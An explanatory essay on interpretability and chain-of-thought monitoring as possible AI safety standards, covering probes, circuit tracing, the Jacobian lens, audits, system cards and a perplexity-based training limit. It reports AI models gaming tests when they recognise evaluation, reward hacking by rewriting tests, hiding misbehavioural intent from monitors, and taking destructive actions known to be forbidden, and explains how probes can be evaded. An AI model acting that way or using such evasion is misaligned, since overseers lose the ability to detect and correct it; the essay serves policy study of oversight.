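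These results don't rule out using SAEs for exploration, when researchers don't know what they are looking for and so can't train a probe. The Google DeepMind team kept them for that purpose while moving its main effort elsewhere. The episode suggests that standards can require a method too early. A regulator who had required SAEs when they were most popular would have been enforcing a method that one of its leading developers no longer considered a priority.

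### Circuit tracing

An SAE can identify the features that are active at one point in a model, but it can't show how they produce the answer. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers published in 2025, is an attempt to reconstruct the steps in between. The researchers first train transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict the output of a part of the model from its input. They then replace those parts with the transcoders, so that the calculation runs through features that people can label.

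The researchers run this substitute on a single prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one. A feature with an activity of 3 contributes 1.5 to a later feature if the connection between them has a weight of 0.5. The researchers discard the weak links and draw the rest as a graph from the words of the prompt to the answer. In Anthropic's best-known example, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph ran from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin", so the model had apparently worked out the state first.

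Researchers can check a graph by suppressing one of its features in the original model and seeing whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Without that check, the graph describes only the substitute model, which never matches the original exactly. Even a confirmed graph covers only one prompt. The model may answer a similar question by a different route, so a graph of harmless behaviour on one prompt doesn't guarantee harmless behaviour on another. Smith and colleagues are sceptical of transcoders as well as SAEs, and doubt that either will transform the field soon.

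### Steering and the Jacobian lens

Steering goes beyond reading activations and changes them. A researcher picks a direction v that seems to represent a concept and adds some of it to the activation vector h while the model is running:

h ← h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A negative α weakens the concept, and removing the vector's whole component along v is called ablation. The output is a change in what the model writes. If adding a "French" direction makes the model answer in French, the direction has some causal effect, but this doesn't prove that the model normally relies on it to choose a language. A large α may also push the activations far from anything that occurs in normal use, and the model's behaviour may change only because the researcher has disrupted it.

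Steering works only if the researcher has a good direction to start with. Anthropic's Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a systematic way to get one for every token in the model's vocabulary. They took the vector h at a middle layer and calculated how a tiny change in it would alter the final-layer vector y, both at the same token and at later ones. The result is a matrix of derivatives, known as a Jacobian. On a single prompt, this matrix mixes up what the model is generally disposed to say with what it happens to be doing at the time, so the researchers averaged over a thousand prompts:

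J = E[∂y/∂h]

They then multiply J by a particular h and apply the model's usual final step, which turns a vector into a score for each token. This procedure, the Jacobian lens, ranks the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later, though the model may never write any of them. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones, although the model wrote no arithmetic.

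To check that such words influence the model, the researchers asked it to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" was high on the list. The researchers measured how far the activation pointed along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions, then swapped the two amounts and left the rest of the vector unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

A larger experiment compared these word directions with everything else in the activations. The researchers recorded the model's full representation of many concepts and split each one into a part made of word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6–7% of the variation in a typical representation, but swapping only the word part of one concept for another's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainders at the same strength did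 so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers also stopped the concept from re-entering the word directions in later layers.

The lens picks out a small part of the activations that has an unusually large effect on what the model reports about itself. This result is stronger than most lists of features because it includes a causal test. But the lens leaves out most of what the activations contain. It works only for concepts that fit in a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. The output is also a list of words that doesn't show how they relate, so "manipulation" might appear because the model is planning to manipulate someone or because it has noticed that the user is trying to.

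The researchers also tried the lens on safety tests. Its readings included words such as "leverage" and "panic" when nothing in the model's output suggested them. In some tests the lens showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model was treating the situation as an evaluation. When the researchers ablated those representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously behaved well. This suggests that a model may pass some behaviour tests partly because it recognises them as tests.

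The method also works outside Anthropic: Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

### The audit game

It is easier to show that a method finds something interesting than to show that it would help an auditor who doesn't know the answer. Anthropic tested the harder case in 2025. One group of its researchers trained a model with the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models (the automated scorers that developers use in training) by exploiting flaws in their scoring. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model.

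Three of the teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, much as a customer does, and did not find it.

The result is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the successful teams had two advantages over the fourth. They used SAEs, and they also searched the training data, where the researchers had left plenty of traces of the objective. Only four teams took part, and they were looking for a deliberately planted problem. In a real audit there may be nothing to find, so auditors also have to decide when to stop looking.

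Gurnee and colleagues later applied the Jacobian lens to a model with a similar objective, and the words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the readings. In a second model, which tended to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". Neither result depended on searching training data, though the audit game's result may have. But the researchers knew what was wrong with both models before they looked, so they knew which words were significant. A blind test that included some models with nothing wrong with them would be more convincing.

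Third-party evaluators often have roughly the same access as the fourth team. If the game's results apply to real audits, giving outside evaluators the access an employee has, as Amodei proposes, could affect the quality of an audit more than the choice of interpretability method.

### Interpretability in system cards

Anthropic regularly includes interpretability results in its system cards. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the company suppressed the model's internal representation of being tested. Deceptive behaviour then rose more sharply than in any earlier Claude model. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning but released the model.

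Two months later, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it took them, which a behaviour test can't easily show. Better comprehension would help a model that deletes the wrong files because it misread an instruction, but it wouldn't fix one that represents the deletion as forbidden and goes ahead. The finding affected the diagnosis but did not prevent the model's release.

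By November 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability on a larger scale. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how it assessed Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge model then scored the transcript from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

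cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made it better or worse. The objection is a good one. Suppose the model had misbehaved in 2% of all the transcripts, and never in the 43% where awareness influenced a choice. All the misbehaviour would then have come from the other 57%, where the rate would be about 3.5%. If awareness was the only difference between the two groups, 3.5% would be the better estimate for real use. If awareness had no effect on misbehaviour, 2% would still be right. A reader of the card can't tell which is closer to the truth. Anthropic could narrow the range by ablating the representation of being tested and running the same scenarios again, with an ablation of some unrelated direction as a control.

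According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic says that the model often suspects it is being evaluated, which makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company took this into account but still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. Its assessment drew on interpretability research, monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. This list does not show whether Anthropic would have reached a different rating without the interpretability research.

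In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which involved model behavior that people could see without examining activations.

Interpretability also seems to play little part in decisions about dangerous capabilities. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says it judged the model unable to help make novel chemical or biological weapons because of its results across a set of evaluations and some persistent weaknesses. For AI research, the company cites internal measures of how much the model speeds up development, plus external testing. The obvious way to find out whether a model can do something is to have it try. Interpretability would add most where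 a model might be hiding an ability, or behaving well only because it has recognised a test.

One of Anthropic's main claims in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour across the board. It supports this with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the training processes it used for the current models, and its alignment assessment of those models. Interpretability results mainly support the last argument. If they all turned out to be worthless, Anthropic's case would be weaker but mostly intact. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

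The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each of these cards, thinks the final judgements are less systematic than they look. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes" whether a model has crossed a threshold, though he thinks most of the decisions are good. He tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk of Mythos 5.2 is low. If he is right about the process, outsiders could not tell how much any single interpretability result contributed to a decision.

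Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it looked for signs of deception by monitoring the model's chain of thought rather than its activations. Google DeepMind's clearest practical use of interpretability is the Gemini probes, which screen prompts after release to stop dangerous users. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings directly informed the probes' deployment, and they offer their work as a case study for other frontier developers that want to do the same. They don't claim that any release depended on it.

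## Whether interpretability can serve as a standard test

Researchers can learn a lot from an unreliable method because they can run more experiments before they believe a result. A required test has to be more reliable, because the company wants to pass and the release of an expensive model may depend on the result. Such a test needs a defined quantity to measure, a procedure that other people can repeat, known error rates, and results that are comparable across models. Outside testers also need enough access to run it, and it should be hard to train a model to pass without making the model safer. The behaviour tests that developers already use don't meet all of these requirements either, so interpretability should be compared with those tests rather than with a perfect test.

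### The six requirements

Human experts can usually agree on whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, so a probe for such requests has a definite target. Deception is harder to define. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including behaviour that evades oversight. "Systematically" describes a pattern over many outputs, but a probe scores one output at a time. The definition also covers only behaviour, so it excludes a model that is disposed to deceive but hasn't yet done so. Finding such models is one of the main reasons to examine activations.

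A linear probe is fairly easy to replicate, since two testers who train one on the same activations, with the same labels and settings, will get almost the same weights. If the standard doesn't specify the settings, however, they may reach opposite conclusions. For example, one Google DeepMind probe missed nearly all the attacks in very long prompts and another caught nearly all of them, because they combined the token scores differently. A developer using either probe could truthfully report that it had "probed the model". SAEs and circuit tracing depend even more on the tester's judgement, because somebody has to label the features and decide which links to ignore.

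Developers can measure a misuse probe's error rates on any set of prompts that experts have labelled. For deception that arises without prompting, they would need confirmed cases, which are scarce because successful deception goes unnoticed. If researchers collected 100 cases and a probe caught 95, its true catch rate would lie between about 89% and 98%, with 95% confidence, so it might miss as many as one case in nine or as few as one in fifty.

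Interpretability is at its greatest disadvantage to behaviour tests when the aim is to rank models. An evaluator can put the same thousand questions to every model, but a probe normally works only on the model whose activations it was trained on. Another model's activation vectors may have a different number of dimensions, and even if the number is the same, training will probably have put the concepts in different directions. Each model therefore needs its own probe, and if one model scores 0.2 and another 0.4, the difference may come from the models or from the probes.

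An outside evaluator needs the model's activations, or at least a way to run code on them. Developers have reason to worry about leaks of weights and trade secrets, but they could let evaluators run approved analyses on the company's own machines and take only the results. The evaluator would then need proof that the activations came from the model customers use and not from a better-behaved version. These problems have more to do with contracts and engineering than with science, so access is probably the easiest requirement to meet.

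Resistance to training may be the hardest requirement for a standard test to meet. Suppose a linear probe with weights w = (1, 0) and constant b = −1 reads a toy model's two activations. A deceptive output produces the activations (3, 0), so w · x + b is 2 and the probe gives a probability of deception of 0.88. The developer then adds a penalty for high probe scores to the model's training. The model can lower its score either by no longer deceiving or by moving the same information to (0, 3), and the penalty does not distinguish between the two. If the model moves the information, w · x + b is −1 and the probability falls to 0.27, but the deception continues and later layers can learn to read the information from its new position.

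A tester could respond by training a new probe on the finished model with data that the developer has never seen. That would help, but a deceptive model could still get through if the developer keeps discarding versions that fail and submitting new ones, even if the test's scores are never used in training. Suppose a test wrongly passes a deceptive model 10% of the time. If a developer submits five deceptive versions and the results are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes. Whether a standard relied on probes or behaviour tests, it would have to limit the number of attempts or make developers report them.

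### Error rates when deception is rare

Even a probe with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a probe flags 95% of deceptive outputs and 1% of honest ones, and that 1 output in 1,000 is deceptive. In a million outputs, the probe would flag 950 of the 1,000 deceptive ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 honest ones. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged outputs (8.7%) would be deceptive.

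In general, if *r* is the share of outputs that are deceptive, *s* the share of those that the probe catches and *f* the share of honest outputs that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = *sr* / (*sr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

The answer depends heavily on *r*, which is a fact about the data and not about the probe:

| Deceptive outputs | Deceptive outputs flagged, per million | Honest outputs flagged, per million | Share of flags that are correct |
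|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A 99% accuracy requirement would be a bad standard here because a probe that never flags anything would meet it. If 1 in 1,000 outputs is deceptive, the probe classifies 99.0% of outputs correctly, while one that never flags anything classifies 99.9% correctly.

A workable standard would have to fix at least the following:

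- what counts as a deceptive output, and who labels the test data;
- whether the probe scores a token, an answer or a whole conversation;
- the mix of test data, including the share that is deceptive;
- the threshold for a flag, with a limit on missed cases and a separate limit on false alarms;
- what the developer must do with a flagged output.

These choices affect the reviewers' workload as well as the result. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag, 10,940 flags take about 910 hours. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.095%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need to see no false alarms in about 3,000 honest outputs.

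Judging a whole model by its flags is harder still. The deceptive model in the example gets 10,940 flags per million outputs. A completely honest model whose probe has a slightly higher false alarm rate of 1.1% would get 11,000, so a regulator who ranked the two by flags would rate the honest model as worse. A pass mark for models would therefore require testers to measure each probe's false alarm rate very precisely on the model being tested.

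### The case for a requirement

Supporters of an interpretability requirement can argue that behaviour tests are weak because a model that recognises a test can behave well in it and differently afterwards. Internal readings from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that such recognition often influences what a model does. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei argues that behaviour is unreliable evidence when the tester is looking for deceit, and compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) makes a similar argument about outside evaluators, whose tests it likens to biology without a microscope.

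Opponents can reply that developers could make their tests more realistic and monitor models in ordinary use. They can also point out that the evidence from the Mythos audit comes from interpretability, so anyone who thinks interpretability readings are too unreliable for a standard should be cautious about using them to discredit behaviour tests. But developers already trust these readings enough to publish them as evidence about their models, which supports using them in a standard.

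Amodei hoped for a "brain scan" that would have a high chance of finding many kinds of problem, including a tendency to lie or seek power and vulnerability to jailbreaks. He expected formal tests like this to become a key part of how Anthropic releases its most capable models, and the company aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Yet he opposed a legal requirement "at least at this stage", because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred a duty for companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release, so that they could learn from each other and the public could see which ones behave more responsibly.

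His reluctance carries some weight because a mandate might have benefited his company, which planned to use interpretability for commercial advantage. He was also judging the tools as they stood in 2025, and they have improved since. But a reliable scan does not seem close, since Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has warned that audits need new techniques.

Supporters might answer that nobody will develop good measures until someone has a reason to want them. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes that federal agencies give preference to more interpretable models when they buy AI. Unlike a mandate, this would leave other models on sale. The agencies would still need to rank models by interpretability, which the memo acknowledges is currently hard to define. It suggests that the National Institute of Standards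 and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, could start work on standard metrics, but calls this "potentially premature".

### The case against

The most basic objection is that there is no list of a model's real concepts and intentions to check interpretability results against. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If he is right, the features covered at most about 3% of them, and finding no problems in those features would reveal little about the rest.

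Supporters reply that researchers can create ground truth by deliberately training a flaw into a model, as Anthropic did in its audit game. This is a good way to compare two methods, but it doesn't establish how often either would catch a flaw that nobody planted, since a model might represent such a flaw quite differently.

Opponents also object that the methods depend on one architecture. If a law required tools designed for the layered structure of today's language models, a developer with a different and perhaps safer design might have to wait for new rules or abandon it. A standard could avoid this by specifying the labelled examples and the final check without fixing which internal numbers to read. The evaluator would then have to choose those numbers, because the developer might pick the ones that gave the most flattering result.

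Interpretability results may also fail to generalise. The Gemini probe did much worse on attacks disguised as stories, and a deception probe trained on lies that researchers requested could do as badly on unprompted ones. Supporters can answer that behaviour tests have the same problem, and that a second imperfect test is still useful if it fails in different cases. Suppose a behaviour test and a probe each miss 30% of deceptive models. If their failures are unrelated, only 9% of deceptive models get past both, but if they miss the same models, 30% still do.

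Much of the disagreement is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. Blind trials on many models, some with planted flaws and some without, would do much to settle this for planted flaws, but not for flaws that arise naturally. Until such trials are done, the argument against requiring a deception probe is stronger. Misuse probes are much closer to being a usable test, but a regulator has little reason to insist on them, because a second language model that reads the prompts can do the same job, though it costs more to run.

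### What the existing texts require

The safety chapter of the EU code, which the European Commission says is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models, does not use the word "interpretability". But signatories must give their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including "as appropriate" its activations, its gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output) and its logits (the scores for each possible next token). Independent external evaluators get access on the same terms. Evaluators therefore have some basis for asking to see a model's internals, though nobody has to examine them. For outside evaluators who help monitor a model after release, the code lists access to model versions and chains of thought, but not activations.

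Samwald and colleagues also list a lack of "appropriate model explainability or transparency" among possible sources of systemic risk. Their examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, attacks by testers and models with deliberately planted flaws, but no interpretability method. They use the phrase "inner workings" once, in a passage about written reasoning that represents those workings.

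The code's general wording could still come to require interpretability. Signatories promise evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the code defines as the forefront of relevant research, beyond the best practice that providers already accept. They must also use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise deception during evaluations, such as a model underperforming on purpose. If an interpretability test became clearly the best way to catch such a model, the AI Office, which supervises these providers for the EU, could argue that a signatory that ignored the test had broken its promise. The signatory could answer by showing that another method worked as well, because the code allows alternatives that achieve equal or better outcomes.

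California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act mainly require disclosure and let developers choose their own tests. This is close to the approach Amodei recommended. Such laws don't need to name a technique, so a developer can cite interpretability results in what it publishes or rely on other evidence.

The companies that signed the White House Accord promise to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models during training and deployment, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). They could do this by using probes or reading transcripts. None of the four commitments mentions interpretability or activations. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document specifies no single testing methodology, though the companies will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those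 meetings could later produce an interpretability requirement.

The Paris declaration of November 2026, whose signatories include nine governments, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, does not mention interpretability or model internals either. The signatories want common technical standards and evaluation results that are comparable between countries (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Interpretability results are particularly hard to compare, so this aim favours behaviour tests, though it does not exclude other methods. Developers also agree to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", which gives evaluators no new right to access activations.

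### Requiring a method or requiring a result

A regulator can require a particular method, or require a result and let the developer choose how to show it. A method rule might oblige every developer to train a linear probe on a given set of labelled answers and report its errors. An auditor can easily check compliance, but the rule stays in force after researchers have found a better method, as could have happened with SAEs. In its commentary on the White House Accord, National Law Review similarly says that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing may age considerably better than exact technical rules.

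A result rule for hidden flaws could be a blind audit. An independent body might take 20 copies of a developer's model, train a flaw into ten of them and leave the other ten alone. The developer's auditors, who wouldn't be told which copies were flawed, would pass if they identified at least nine of the flawed copies and cleared at least nine of the others. They could use any method, including probes, searching training data and reading chains of thought. Someone who tossed a coin for each copy would pass about once in 8,700 attempts.

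The scheme resembles the backtesting of banks' risk models, with planted flaws in place of daily trading results. It would rule out guesswork but measure skill only roughly. Auditors who found nine flaws out of ten might have a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The outcome would also depend on who designed the flaws, since easy ones would let everybody pass. And because the audit would test the auditors' methods on altered copies, it would not show that the original model was safe.

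A rule that requires a result is of little use if nobody can measure the result. If a regulator told developers to "show that the model is not deceptive" without specifying a method, each developer would pick the evidence that suited it, and the regulator would have no way to compare the answers. The regulator would need something like the blind audit to decide how much weight to give each type of evidence.

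Interpretability could change what developers do under a well-designed result rule, even if no standard mentions it. If only auditors with access to activations passed the blind audits, every developer would have to learn interpretability methods or hire someone who knew them. If auditors who used only transcripts and training data passed just as often, developers would have little reason to use interpretability for compliance, whatever its value for research.

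## Monitoring a model's written reasoning and the proposal for common training limits

The transcripts that auditors read often include the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, which anyone with the text can read without examining the model's activations. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use the chain of thought like scratch paper, noting an intermediate result and using it several steps later. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) notes that models reason this way mainly because it improves their performance. The benefit for safety is a side effect, and developers could lose it.

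In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second language model usually reads the first model's reasoning. A coding agent asked to fix a program so that it passes a set of tests might rewrite the tests instead. A reviewer could easily miss this among thousands of lines of new code, but the agent may have stated the plan in its reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), models were often forthright enough to write "Let's hack".

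### Hiding the reasoning from graders

A developer who finds a model writing that it intends to misbehave will be tempted to penalise such thoughts in training. OpenAI tried this and found that most of the misbehaviour continued, while the model learned to hide its intent. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of its tasks and says so every time. After training with the penalty, it cheats on 6% of tasks and says so on only 1% of tasks. The monitor's count has fallen by 90%, but cheating has fallen by only 40%, and the developer can no longer see most of the cheating that remains.

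OpenAI therefore recommended in March 2025 that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Developers would hide the reasoning from the automated graders that score a model's attempts during training, so that the graders judge only the answer or action. Unrestricted reasoning may contain things a company wouldn't want its customers to read, so OpenAI suggested that a separate model could write a clean summary for them.

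This rule is more definite than most interpretability methods. An auditor with access to the training code could check what the graders receive, and the check would work for any model that reasons in text. But following the rule doesn't guarantee readable reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points out that the same model writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training on the answer may change the reasoning too. Developers might also build models that do more of their reasoning in activations rather than words.

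Four months after OpenAI's recommendation, researchers at several competing companies supported the idea. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), was co-written by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and METR. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton and OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever among the position paper's endorsers. However, the paper's advice to developers, as Crouse quotes it, was only to "consider the impact of development decisions on CoT monitorability" (CoT is short for chain of thought). A company could follow that advice and still make a decision that reduced monitorability. So although the paper is good evidence that researchers at rival companies agreed on the problem, it does little to show that their employers adopted the same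 practice.

Even a company that accepts the rule can break it by mistake. OpenAI discovered that its graders had seen some models' reasoning during training. It investigated and concluded that this probably had little effect on how well monitors could read those models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI evidently treats the rule as more than a suggestion, since it published the breach and an outside organisation reviewed its findings. But a standard that relied on developers' intentions would have missed the error, so an effective standard would need automatic checks on what graders receive.

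Written rules have not gone as far. The EU's code lists access to chains of thought for outside evaluators, but that access is of little use if the developer has already trained the model to write harmless-looking reasoning.

### Measuring monitorability

To find out whether a chain of thought is still worth reading, a developer has to measure monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from it. OpenAI introduced a set of tests for this in December 2025, in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, uses a score called g-mean²:

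g-mean² = (share of misbehaviour caught) × (share of good behaviour correctly left alone)

A monitor that catches 80% of misbehaviour and clears 95% of good behaviour scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that never flags anything scores zero, however rare misbehaviour is, so the score avoids the main flaw of simple accuracy. But a monitor that catches 95% and clears 80% also scores 0.76, even though it raises four times as many false alarms. For a million outputs, of which 1,000 involve misbehaviour, that is about 200,000 false alarms instead of 50,000. As with probes, a regulator would still need a separate limit for each kind of error.

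The score also depends on which model does the monitoring. OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort, and a weaker monitor would presumably get less from the same text. Developers who want to compare models would therefore have to agree on a monitor as well as a set of tests. OpenAI has made this easier by releasing most of the test data and the code for calculating the score (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so other developers can run much of the same evaluation.

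OpenAI tested how well several frontier models could control what they wrote in their reasoning, and the models did surprisingly badly. OpenAI found this early result encouraging, because a model that can't control its chain of thought may also be unable to disguise it. In two families of open-weight models, larger models had somewhat more control, but control decreased with more training after the initial stage and with longer reasoning.

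A chain of thought can also become less informative without the model trying to hide anything, because a more capable model may need fewer written steps for the same task. Crouse reports that the position paper left open how much of the monitorability seen so far came from models needing to reason in writing and how much came from habit. The distinction matters because the next change in training could remove a habit, while a model can't simply stop writing down steps it needs.

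*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring can also fail on tasks for which models need their written reasoning. The experiments tested only harmless behaviours in models with at most 31 billion weights, so they don't show how often a frontier model could conceal a dangerous plan. By the paper's own account, a model could also get a perfect score on its measure by listing every possible influence on its answer, which would tell a monitor very little.

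*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish several indicators instead of a single score. It treats monitoring as a sequence of five conditions, each with its own indicator. One is that the chain of thought exists and that the model needs it for complex reasoning. If several indicators show a problem at once, the earliest unmet condition shows where monitoring first failed. This would be more useful than a single score, because a developer whose model has stopped writing out its reasoning needs a different remedy from one whose monitor has become too weak to follow the reasoning.

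OpenAI's standard evaluations have since shown lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra than for earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*. When Astra misbehaved, its reasoning contained less evidence of it. A chain of thought with no sign of misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour from Astra than from earlier models. These results don't mean that Astra misbehaved more often or hid its reasoning on purpose.

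The decline is a problem for anyone who wants to make chain-of-thought monitoring a lasting requirement. A rule that every developer must run a monitor would still be easy to check, but it would provide less protection with each generation of models. A standard could instead require developers to stop at some point if they can no longer monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a rule of this kind.

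### Perplexity as a measure of progress

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki argues that developers should track a single number, perplexity, and use it to set shared limits. Perplexity comes from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Later stages, called post-training, teach the resulting base model to follow instructions, refuse some requests and reason at length.

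To calculate perplexity, a developer runs the base model on text that it has not seen and records the probability pᵢ that it gave to each token that actually came next. For N tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.25, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.11 and 1.39. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 0.73, so the perplexity is 2.07. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

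Pachocki gives the following log-perplexities for OpenAI's main test data. The third column converts each to the geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
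| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown, but he expects further transformative capabilities |

The differences in prediction look small compared with the differences in capability. Pachocki stresses that it wasn't clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which value. He sees this as a reason to track perplexity, because developers can't write a test for an ability nobody has thought of, and older benchmarks stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. This uncertainty also makes it hard to choose a limit. A regulator who picks 0.70 can't say which danger the limit prevents, or whether that danger would already have appeared at 0.72. The evidence also comes from a single company's models, which differed in many ways besides perplexity.

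Pachocki thinks there is little time to settle the matter. OpenAI had posed open mathematical problems to its models for more than a year, and when it switched to the model at about 0.76, the model suddenly began solving one after another. He thinks something similar could happen in research on pretraining as early as 2027. AI would then find ways to build much stronger base models faster than researchers could learn to monitor them. He admits that pretraining research relies more than mathematics on experiments, which take time and computing power, but says that people in the field have often missed simple ideas for years.

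### What the limit would require

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach a "concrete milestone". His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which could conceivably come from interpretability. Developers would then agree on the next limit and milestone. He also wants shared norms for evaluating these models, and safety cases that testers have tried to break before anyone uses the models. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

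Pachocki forecasts that new capabilities may appear in the range of 0.68–0.70, but he doesn't propose that range as the limit. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also doesn't say how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. Eight days later OpenAI's leaders took up the idea in their statement on human control, adding that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. That day, chief executive Sam Altman called limits on superintelligence "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

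OpenAI's monitorability tests could supply some of those details. For example, developers could agree not to cross the limit until a new kind of monitor caught 95% of misbehaviour on a shared test set and wrongly flagged no more than 1% of good behaviour. That would at least give them a result to check, though evaluation awareness could distort it.

### The tokenizer objection

Developers use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens before a model reads it. On the day Pachocki published his proposal, Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This lowers their perplexity per token, so they would seem closer to any fixed limit.

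Splitting a word into more tokens can lower the average negative log probability per token, because the later parts of a word are easy to guess. Suppose a model gives the next word, "monitorability", a probability of 0.2. If the word is one token, its negative log probability is 1.61. If another tokenizer splits it into "monitor" and "ability", an equally good model could give "monitor" a probability of 0.25 and then "ability" a probability of 0.8. The word's probability is still 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the total is still 1.61, but the average per token is only 0.80.

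The same thing happens with a whole test set. For example, two hypothetical companies' models might read the same million bytes of text (a byte normally stores one plain English letter). Log-perplexity is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250,000 | 320,000 |
| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.625 |
| Total | 200,000 nats | 200,000 nats |
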